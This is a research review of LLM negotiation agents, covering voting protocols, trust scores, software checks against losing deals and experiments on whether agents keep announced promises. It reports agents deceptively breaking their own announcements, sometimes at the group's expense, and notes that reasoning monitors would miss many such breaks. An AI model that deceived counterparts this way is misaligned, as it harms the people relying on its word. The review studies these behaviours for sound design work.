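| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached the most agreements but the fewest sound ones. Judging a protocol by its agreement rate would therefore reward agents for accepting deals they should have refused.

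The researchers then let agents carry trust scores from one game to the next. The scores ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. Agents didn't see transcripts of earlier games, so the scores were all they had to go on. The researchers compared three ways of updating them:

- **Free judgment:** The model rates each party's behavior by its own criteria.
- **A rubric:** The model calculates five measures, such as how often a party's rejection was decisive.
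- **A beta reputation system:** The model counts good and bad behavior, such as keeping a commitment or inventing a new objection after the others have met the old one. Ordinary code turns the counts into a score.

The reputation score is (*P* + 1)/(*P* + *N* + 2), where *P* and *N* are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. Each game that produces evidence adds one point in total, divided between *P* and *N* in proportion to the number of good and bad observations. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight after every game. Three good observations and one bad one in the first game would give *P* = 0.75 and *N* = 0.25, for a score of 0.58.

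With all three methods, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game in the main setting. The reputation system was the most consistent across models. With free judgment, some hard bargainers trusted the saboteur more than the flexible agents did, possibly because they saw its constant refusals as a sign of reliability.

Recognizing the saboteur wasn't enough, however. The researchers focused on the reasoning versions of Grok and Gemini, which respected their thresholds and had room to improve. Giving them accurate scores did not significantly raise agreement in any condition. These are the agreement rates with free judgment in a second setting, which had one hard bargainer and three flexible agents:

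| Information in the prompt | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Real scores, no guidance | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Guidance, every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Guidance, random scores | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Guidance, real scores | 68.5% | 52.5% |

Grok's agreement rate was 23 points higher with scores and guidance on how to use them than with no scores. In the main setting, Grok's rate rose by 12 points and Gemini's didn't change. Guidance with fixed or random scores produced no significant improvement, so the agents needed both informative scores and guidance.

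This happens because the voting rule requires every honest party to accept once the saboteur refuses, as in the worked example. But hard bargainers often rejected deals that met their threshold, holding out for better terms. In the main setting, such a holdout blocked an acceptable deal in about 90% of the failed games for Gemini agents with trust scores, and in up to 48% for Grok. The agent holding out usually distrusted the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive.

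The guidance told proposers to treat a persistent blocker's vote as lost and satisfy everyone else. It told voters that waiting for such a party could leave them worse off than settling with the parties they trusted. Grok's hard bargainers then rejected fewer acceptable deals. In a second setting, Grok agents received the guidance along with scores from earlier, unguided games. Agreement rose by an average of 25 points over those games, almost the same as when the agents formed their own scores under guidance. The improvement therefore came from how the agents used the scores rather than from better scores.

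Guidance this specific amounts to explaining how to win the game. It suits a game where four of five agents must agree and one is a saboteur, but two saboteurs could block every deal no matter how the others voted. Software could also announce after each failed round which votes would have changed the result. TASMAN didn't test this, but it would directly address the agents' most common oversight.

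### Voting, consensus and judges

LLM agents also vote when they work together on a question with a correct answer. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) compared three families of rules on seven sets of such questions. Under consensus, agents take turns agreeing or disagreeing with the current answer until enough of them agree in a row. Under voting, they discuss for three rounds and then choose among their final answers. Under the judge rule, a new agent reads those answers and writes its own.

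With Llama 3 8B, consensus did best on questions that mainly required knowledge, while voting and the judge did better on most of the reasoning tests. The differences were less consistent with the larger Llama 3 70B. The table gives the 70B model's scores on four of the tests. The voting column leaves out approval voting, which usually failed to produce a decision.

| Test | Voting | Consensus | Judge | One agent, reasoning step by step |
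|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Multistep reasoning (StrategyQA) | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD 2.0) | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Hard mathematics (Math-lvl-5) | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 26.7 |

A single agent often did as well as the group or better. On StrategyQA, the small model's accuracy tended to fall as agents talked for more rounds before voting. This may have put the voting rules at a disadvantage, since agents usually reached consensus in only a round or two. Voting and judging also took about three times as much computing time as consensus.

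Approval voting lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. The small model's agents approved so many that 59% of discussions on one test were still tied in the fifth round, when the software stopped them. A group choosing among deals could tie in the same way, so approval voting needs a tie-breaking rule. Showing who had proposed each answer made no clear difference.

The rest of these results may not carry over to negotiation. Kaesberg's agents all shared the goal of answering correctly, so none had a reason to vote strategically or mislead the judge. Agents representing different users might vote for whatever benefits their own side, and knowing who made a proposal could matter a great deal. A judge would also have to decide whose interests to favor, which it could not settle by being more accurate.

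### Deals that limit later deals

The groups described so far each voted on one complete deal. Large negotiations often proceed through a series of smaller agreements instead. At climate conferences, for example, pairs and small groups of countries work out parts of the outcome. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this process. Players take turns choosing a partner and offering a deal in which either or both commit to certain actions. If the partner accepts, the commitments are permanent, though players can add more later. Players receive their payoffs only at the end.

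The payoffs depend on goals, each of which requires a set of commitments. Some goals yield payoffs in proportion to the commitments made, while others yield nothing until every required commitment is made. A player may benefit from some goals and lose from others, so a deal between two players can harm a third that took no part in it.

Such a deal can also hurt a player that accepted it. Suppose agent 1 immediately gains 5 points from a deal that also supplies two of the three commitments needed for an all-or-nothing goal. If two other agents later agree on the third commitment, the goal is met and agent 1 loses 20 points. It is then 15 points worse off overall and cannot withdraw. Benac and colleagues call such offers poison pills.

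There are several ways to estimate what a partial set of commitments is worth. One counts only the immediate payoff. A cautious method assumes that the goals a player likes will be achieved anyway, so it mainly weighs the harm a new commitment could do. A third assumes that other players will carry out credible threats, so it favors securing gains early, even at a short-term loss. The table shows how each method changed the players' total payoff, compared with no negotiation, in games where their interests often clashed.

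| Method | Mostly harmful goals, with poison pills | Mostly beneficial goals |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate payoff | −12.8 | +46.9 |
| Cautious | +11.6 | −260.5 |
| Secure gains early | −196.6 | +53.7 |

The −260.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 240, but the cautious method also lowered the total by 82.7 points in five games based on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise. That estimate has a large standard error too. In the same games, the method that secures gains early raised the total by 26.6 points. No method was best in every kind of game, and several of these results were worse than not negotiating at all.

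The players were algorithms that knew everyone's preferences and every goal's requirements. LLM agents usually have to guess both, so they would probably find it even harder to tell a useful first step from a harmful one. A protocol can reduce this risk by keeping the smaller deals provisional until the whole group votes on the full set, though the parties then lose the security of settling some terms early.

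## Preventing deals that hurt an agent's own side

An agreement can follow every rule of a protocol and still leave one side worse off than no deal. Suppose the buyer's agent in the shipment example offers $8 a unit for 600 units, and the supplier's agent accepts in the right format before the deadline. If each unit costs the supplier $8.40, the supplier loses $240. The protocol can't detect this loss unless the supplier reveals its costs, so the supplier's own software has to check for it.

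PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory.

### Five errors and their symptoms

Suppose two agents are negotiating the sale of a used laptop. The seller needs at least $900 and the buyer can pay up to $1,200, except where the table gives other limits.

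| Error | In the transcript | In the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting below threshold | The seller accepts $850 | A loss for the seller, but a higher agreement rate |
| Failing to walk away | The seller needs $1,100 and the buyer can pay only $850, but they keep haggling | Extra rounds, or a deal that must hurt somebody |
| Missing an integrative trade | The agents settle price, warranty and delivery separately and never trade one for another | Both sides gain, but the efficiency ratio is below 1 |
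| Conceding too early | The buyer raises its offer several times before the seller moves | A normal efficiency ratio, but a small share of the gains for the buyer |
| Revealing a private value | The seller writes that it can't go below $900 | A price close to $900 |

The agreement rate does not show any of these errors. Conceding too early and revealing a private value can lead to the same final price, so an evaluator needs the transcript to tell them apart. When price is the only issue, the efficiency ratio is 1 for every deal between the two sides' limits.

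### Losing deals between off-the-shelf models

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Dirk Bergemann and colleagues had language models bargain over the price of one item, with each agent knowing only its own limit. The agents acted through commands. Only `make_offer`, which names a price, and `respond_to_offer`, which accepts or rejects an offer, could create a deal. Messages went through a separate `send_message` command and were not binding. Other commands let an agent look up past prices, wait or quit. Talks lasted up to ten rounds, with at most three commands per turn.

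Five models from 2025 negotiated against each other and against themselves, as both buyer and seller. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would hurt at least one side.

The prompt told every agent to calculate its gain before each decision and never to accept a negative one. When a profitable deal existed, every model accepted losses in less than 1% of negotiations. When none existed, buyers accepted losses in at most 0.4%, but sellers did so more often, especially when the buyer was OpenAI's o3. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. A written rule therefore works most of the time, but it can fail against a stronger bargainer.

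The study also shows that conceding too early can hurt a buyer. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave up an average of 67% of its remaining room in each round. It won 24.3% of the available gains in the deals it made and reached a deal in 86.4% of the negotiations where one was possible, both the lowest figures of any buyer. The best buyer, o3, conceded 47% per round, won 47.2% of the gains and reached a deal in 98% of those negotiations.

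However, conceding fast isn't always a mistake. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model but still won 77% of the gains. It had room to concede because it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs.

### Training that rewards closing the deal

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain better. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then used reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1. For each item and pair of price limits, the model negotiated eight times, and training made the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely.

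The score for each attempt was

0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistency + share of the gains

where each part ranges from 0 to 1. Consistency meant, for example, not accepting a worse deal than one the agent had already rejected. The share of the gains counted as zero if there was no deal, and also if the agent accepted a loss.

A seller that made no format errors and bargained consistently would therefore score 1.5 for walking away from a bad deal, and the same 1.5 for accepting it. A profitable deal that gave it only a tenth of the gains would score 1.6. The model had a reason to close deals but no direct reason to avoid losing ones. The results against GPT-4.1 fit this explanation:

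| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the gains | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's agreement rate when a deal was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's losing deals when no deal could benefit both | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation made the models more demanding, and reinforcement learning largely undid this. After imitation, the 14B seller got better terms but made so few deals that it earned less overall. Against o3-mini, an opponent it hadn't trained with, the 8B seller accepted losses in 4% of the impossible negotiations before any training and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller hardly ever accepted losses at any stage. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals below the threshold but didn't test one.

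### Knowing what the other side wants

Knowing the other side's priorities should help an agent make integrative trades. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), using a car sale with ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights for the terms, and some also received a list ranking the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible.

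The main experiment used Qwen3-235B for both roles, with 100 negotiations per condition. The scores below range from 0 (the agent's walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal contract).

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

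Giving the seller information about the buyer helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller benefited.

The agents had understood the information. A language model extracted their beliefs about the other side from their written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs correctly identified one of the seller's five main priorities and the seller's preferred direction on it. Informed sellers also became more accurate, though more slowly.

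To see how the agents used these beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the agent's previous one. They measured whether the new offer moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted and whether it improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. A good trade does both, but when the agents made concessions, their own most important terms usually stayed about the same or got worse.

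When the buyer and seller had different preferences for terms such as the car model or interior, the buyer got its preferred option in 63–91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return, and the average difference was less than $1,000. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how important price was to either side.

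### Tracing a bad result to its cause

When two language models reach a poor deal, it is hard to tell which was at fault. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one side with a program whose private information and rules the researchers know. The program has a price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules, with some randomness, turn these into offers, acceptances and walkouts. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but can't change its decisions. Each tested agent faces the same 1,800 price negotiations, and in a third of them no deal could benefit both sides.

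These are some results for negotiations where such a deal existed. The scripts are simple programs that give up a fixed percentage of their remaining room with each offer. A failed negotiation counts as zero in the last column.

| Agent | Agreements | Share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
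| Script conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| Script conceding 10% | 94.5% | 29.0% |
| Script conceding 1% | 92.2% | 27.3% |

Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal when no deal could benefit both sides, and the other did so once in 600 negotiations. The sellers that faced o3 did much worse. These 13 models are mostly newer, but their opponent is also easier, because its decisions follow fixed rules and its messages only accompany them. A rule-based program like this doesn't test whether an agent can resist a clever opponent that looks for the agent's weaknesses.

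To find out why an agent falls short, Zhang and colleagues repeat its negotiations with more information. In one version, the agent receives the exact probabilities of the program's hidden traits, given the talks so far. In another, it learns the traits themselves. The researchers then compare its results with those of a reference strategy calculated from the program's rules:

- If exact probabilities help, the agent was drawing poor conclusions from the talks.
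- If learning the traits helps further, the agent was losing value because it was still uncertain about them.
- Whatever gap remains comes from using the information badly.

For Claude Opus 4.7, exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, but learning the traits closed all of it. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap came from using information badly, so better estimates of the other side's limits wouldn't have helped it, but a program that chose its offers might have.

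The result for Claude Opus 4.7 limits the conclusions one can draw from the car-sale experiment. A strong model can exploit private information about its opponent, at least when that information is a price limit and the right response is to offer a price close to it. Turning a ranked list of priorities into a series of trades across ten terms is much harder.

All 13 models also earned less against programs whose friendly or threatening messages reflected their stance than against programs whose messages revealed little, by up to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain worse.

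### Which agents win

The largest tournament varied the agents' instructions but ran every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write the prompts, and every agent negotiated against every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 in the published version.

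Agents with warmer prompts, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached more deals and left a better impression on the other side. They got less from the deals they reached, while more dominant agents got more. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents still did better overall because far fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. The winning agent combined conventional negotiation preparation with techniques specific to language models.

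The advantage of warmth may not carry over to newer models. GPT-4o-mini reached only about half of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, so an agent could gain a lot by avoiding failed negotiations. Current models reach nearly all of them, so a warm agent would gain little and would still tend to accept worse terms. None of these studies tested this directly.

Yale publicized a similar tournament in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes an analysis of five models but doesn't name them or the winner. Its numbers match those of Bergemann and colleagues, four of whom are at Yale, so it almost certainly describes the same study and isn't separate evidence. In that study, o3 did best in both roles, but its lead is weak evidence about how models released since would perform.

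The choice of model also matters when agents trade real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. In *Project Swap* (2026), a later Anthropic experiment with books, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

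### Checks before an agent commits

Since prompts don't reliably prevent these errors, an agent's software can check its offers and acceptances before sending them.

| Error | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting below threshold | Calculate the deal's value in ordinary code and block it if it is too low | Somebody has to supply accurate scores |
| Failing to walk away | Quit once the other side has refused the agent's limit | The other side might have given way in the next round |
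| Missing an integrative trade | Propose a different package before accepting | An extra round, and perhaps the loss of the current offer |
| Conceding too early | Limit how much value the agent can give up per round | More failed negotiations |
| Revealing a private value | Keep the threshold out of the model's prompt, or search outgoing messages for it | The model can't plan around a limit it doesn't know, and a search misses paraphrases |

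Software outside the model has to check each deal against the agent's limit, because a model that breaks its limit can also fail to follow an instruction to check it. The software should check outgoing offers as well as acceptances, since the other side can accept a bad offer immediately. For a single price, the check takes only one comparison.

The difficult part is putting every relevant cost into the score. GPT-4o-mini never made a losing deal in the basic version of TERMS-Bench, where it only had to compare a price with its limit. In a version where profit also depended on resale value, delivery costs and overheads, about a third of its deals lost money.

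None of these experiments compared agents with and without a software block. Cosentino and colleagues built one into their car sale, but they set each agent's threshold at the value of its worst possible contract, so the block would have stopped almost nothing. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support for calculating values in code. Its statistical agents, which calculated their offers, earned more than either people or language models, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

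When a working block prevents an agent from accepting losing deals, negotiating too long wastes messages but doesn't risk a loss. Walking away early therefore mainly saves time, and it makes the most sense when the agent has other sellers or buyers to try.

**Looking for a better package.** In the two-good example, suppose agent 1 receives an offer of the even split, which is worth 150 to it. Before accepting, its software could propose 75 units of A and 25 of B for agent 1, which would give both agents 175. But if each new offer cancels the previous one, as in the simple schema described earlier, agent 1 could lose the 150. The protocol would need to let agents suggest an alternative while the current offer stays open.

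Cosentino and colleagues tested a related rule that required agents to name something to give up, something to ask for in return, and a complete package before every offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the deals were no closer to Pareto efficiency, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 negotiations per condition, the rise could be chance. The agents wrote sensible individual trades, but their successive proposals didn't fit together. A program that searched for packages and calculated their value might do better than prompting the model to think of them.

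**Slowing concessions.** A strict limit on how fast an agent concedes could easily hurt the agent. In TERMS-Bench, the script that conceded 1% of its remaining room per offer earned less than the one that conceded 30%, and it more often failed to reach a deal. A more selective check would allow a large concession on one term only if the agent gained something on another.

**Protecting private values.** The software should normally keep an agent's limit private, because it can't know in advance whether the two sides' limits overlap. It should let the agent reveal the limit only as a last step before leaving. Sharing limits can help when no deal is possible. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, the seller says it can't go below $1,100 and the buyer says it can't go above $850. The buyer then quits, which is the best outcome for both.

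Blocking offers below an agent's threshold can also reveal that threshold. If the agent accepts the first offer that passes, the other side can start low and raise its offer in small steps until the agent says yes. The agent then avoids a loss but gets almost none of the gains from the deal, so it needs a separate target well above its threshold.

**Asking the user.** A person can catch mistakes that no score covers, but frequent questions cause delays. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. Anthropic's coding agent can instead present a whole plan for review before it acts. A negotiating agent could similarly ask its user to approve a range of acceptable deals at the start and ask again only about unusual offers. Users are less able to judge whether a price is good, as the employees with weaker agents showed.

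### When the score leaves something out

The main objection to strict checks is that they can block good deals. Suppose the laptop seller's threshold is $900, and a buyer offers $880 and a spare monitor that the seller values at $50. The offer is worth $930 to the seller, but a check based only on price would reject it. The bilateral-trade study also calculated gains and losses from the price alone, even though its `make_offer` command lets an agent add a side offer.

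Scores can also be wrong about the things they include. In Project Swap, each agent learned about its user's taste in books from a short chat. When Anthropic compared the agents' rankings with the users' own, they agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with about 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. A check based on such a ranking would often block trades for books the user preferred.

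The simplest remedy is to block an offer only when the score covers all of its terms, and to ask the user about the rest:

```
if the offer has terms without a score:  ask the user
else if its value is below the threshold:  block it
else:  let the agent decide
```

The other side can exploit this by adding a worthless extra to every bad offer, so that they all get referred to the user. The owner can limit such referrals by listing in advance which kinds of extra are worth asking about and having the software value all others at zero.

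## Finding out whether agents keep non-binding agreements

A deal that passes every check is still worth little if the other agent doesn't carry it out, and often nothing forces it to. The agents exchange messages, and then each chooses its own action. A designer can work out from the payoffs whether an agent has a reason to keep its promise, but has to test whether a particular model will keep it.

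### When a promise is enough

Suppose two agents have agreed on a swap and only have to choose a day for the handover. If both come on Thursday, each gets 200 points. If both come on Friday, each gets 180 because the goods are a little less fresh. If they come on different days, each keeps the 150 it started with. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 comes on Thursday | Agent 2 comes on Friday |
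|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 comes on Thursday** | 200, 200 | 150, 150 |
| **Agent 1 comes on Friday** | 150, 150 | 180, 180 |

This is a *coordination game*. If the agents have agreed on Thursday and agent 1 expects agent 2 to be there, coming on Thursday is agent 1's *best reply*, the action with the highest payoff given what the other agent does. An agreement on Friday would hold for the same reason. Meeting on either day is an *equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its action alone. O'Neill and colleagues note that cheap talk can help players choose among several equilibria.

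The decision whether to deliver at all is different. These are the payoffs from the two-good swap, in which each agent promises to send 50 units of one good:

| | Agent 2 delivers | Agent 2 keeps its goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 delivers** | 200, 200 | 100, 250 |
| **Agent 1 keeps its goods** | 250, 100 | 150, 150 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each agent benefits if the other believes its promise, but each always gets 50 more by keeping its own goods, so neither has an incentive to deliver.

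Repeated dealings can give an agent a reason to keep its promise. Suppose that after each swap there is a probability *p* of another, and that an agent never trades again with a partner that has cheated it. Cheating gains 50 points once but loses 50 in each later swap, and there are on average *p*/(1 − *p*) later swaps. An agent therefore does better by keeping its promise if *p* is more than one half. If the agents know which swap is the last, neither has a reason to deliver in it. Cheating in the swap before then loses them no future gains, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier swap.

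All this assumes that agents care only about their payoffs and calculate them correctly. A language model might keep a promise that is against its interest because its training favored honesty, or mistakenly break one it would benefit from keeping.

### Announcements that the software assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players.

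| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. |
| El Farol Bar | Going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go, and −5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0. |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 if anybody volunteers and −5 if nobody does. |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Each player catches up to five fish. If the total exceeds three per player, everyone gets nothing. |
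| Public Goods | Each player contributes up to five tokens and keeps the rest. The pool grows by half, and all players share it equally. |
| Weakest Link | Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Its payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. |

The prompt told the model which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. It also told the model to maximize its outcome. The models did not write their own announcements. For each distinct combination of announcements, the software took the most common of five answers.

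On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The software assigned every possible announcement equally often, so an agent that ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two choices and five times out of six in the three games with six choices, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini had exactly this average and matched the expected rate in each game. Most of the other models were not far below it, so being told that they had announced an action influenced them only modestly.

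Some of the assigned announcements were absurd, which makes this result less alarming. In Weakest Link, a model might be told that it had announced an effort of 5 and that another player had announced 0. It would lose 10 points by keeping its word, and nobody would benefit. Shi and colleagues argue that models that abandon assigned announcements would probably abandon their own as well. But a model might treat an announcement it chose as more of a commitment, and this experiment can't test that.

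The researchers also classified the departures by who would gain if everyone else acted as announced. When a model could gain without harming the group, it departed from its announcement 72.9% of the time, for example by withdrawing an offer to volunteer when another player had also offered. When it could gain at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time.

Games like Weakest Link lower the average, so the gap doesn't mean that the models were holding back. In Weakest Link, a player can sometimes gain by choosing less effort than anyone else, but it would gain more by matching the lowest effort, which harms nobody. In Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable departure harms the group, and GPT-5 took every such opportunity. Oddly, Llama-3.3-70B switched to the cheap dish whenever the software had it announce the expensive one, so it lost points and saved the others money.

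GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 departures from what agents had announced. For most models, the reasoning in most cases showed little or no awareness of going back on an announcement. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for talk of lying would miss these cases.

### Announcements that the agents wrote

In a companion experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents make their own announcements in the same six games. Groups of five played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition 20 times. Each round went as follows:

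1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their actions one after another, and each sees the announcements before its own.
3. All the agents see the full set of announcements and choose their actions.
4. They learn what everyone did and earned. Each then gives the others trust scores from 1 to 5, which it sees again when it next makes a plan.

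The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups of five copies of the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
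| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The lowest and highest rates, 0% and 98.6%, came from different models, but every model's rate varied by more than 60 percentage points between games, so none was consistently honest or dishonest.

Each of the three models broke its fewest, or nearly its fewest, promises in Weakest Link, a coordination game in which an agent does best by choosing 5 if everyone else does. The Claude agents announced 5 and chose it every time, earning 5 points each, the highest payoff the group could reach. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 57% of their announcements in the first round and 11% in the last, and averaged only 0.62 points. An agent that doubts even one of the other four has a reason to lower its effort, so promises in this game are self-enforcing only if every agent believes that all the others will keep theirs.

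Judging by their private plans, agents intended to break most of the announcements they broke. In the conditions with the most breaking, more than 90% of the broken announcements differed from the agent's plan when they were made. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma, at 4.5%. Its agents usually planned and announced the same action, then did something else. That would make sense for an agent that offered to volunteer and then heard someone else offer.

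The plans are imperfect evidence because the text a model generates may not reveal what determined its choice. The planning prompt also had separate questions about the intended action and the announcement, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

### Broken announcements that did no harm

In Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick agents went against their announcements almost equally often, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish in every round, usually after announcing the cheap one, and earned 2.00 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 each that five diners earn when all order the cheap dish. A Llama agent that switched to the cheap dish gave up 3.8 points and saved each of the other four diners 1.2 points.

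Llama's 98.6% in El Farol Bar was similar. Its agents averaged 0.01 points, so they hardly ever went to the bar, and nearly all of their broken announcements must have been promises to go. Crowding hurt nobody, but two of the agents could have gone and earned 10 points each.

A low breaking rate can be just as misleading. Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round of Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped announcing the cheap one, so the drop didn't reflect more cooperation.

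In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first and fewer than 10% by the tenth round. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents had started to contribute. GPT-5.2's average payoff ended at 5.03, almost exactly what players get when nobody contributes. The breaking rate only measures whether announcements predict actions, so a designer also needs the payoffs to judge whether those actions are good.

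### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent among four copies of a different model. These are the average payoffs in Diner's Dilemma when the single agent announced first:

| Group | Single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT-5.2, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
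| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, despite the trust scores. Shi and colleagues attribute them to how the models interpreted announcements. Llama behaved as if announcements were binding and ordered the cheap dish when the others announced it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk and ordered the expensive dish anyway. A lone Llama agent did even worse when it heard everyone else's announcements before making its own.

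The results of the Llama-only groups cast some doubt on this explanation. Everyone in those groups announced the expensive dish and almost everyone ordered the cheap one, so the Llama agents clearly weren't believing each other's announcements. A general tendency to order the cheap dish would also have lowered a lone Llama agent's score among GPT-5.2 or Claude agents. But neither explanation obviously accounts for why two Llama agents earned 2.85 points *more* than the three GPT-5.2 agents in their group. The safer conclusion is that a model's results among its own copies don't predict how it will do in mixed groups.

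### Why messages can make agents steadier without making them honest

A third experiment seems to point the other way. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds. The games ranged from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which the players' interests didn't conflict. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round.

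On average, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, agents were significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and background story, and less steady in five. Pairs that exchanged messages also chose the mutually better outcome more often and earned more.

The switching rate measures whether an agent repeats its own last action, not whether it does what it announced. The two can come apart completely, as these two imaginary agents show:

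| Announcements in four rounds | Actions | Switching | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, deliver, deliver, deliver | Keep, keep, keep, keep | 0% | 100% |
| Deliver, keep, deliver, keep | Deliver, keep, deliver, keep | 100% | 0% |

The GPT-5.2 agents in Diner's Dilemma resemble the first of these. They ordered the expensive dish in every round, so their switching rate was zero, and they broke 96.7% of their announcements. The three experiments are therefore compatible, because messages can make behavior more regular even when they predict it poorly.

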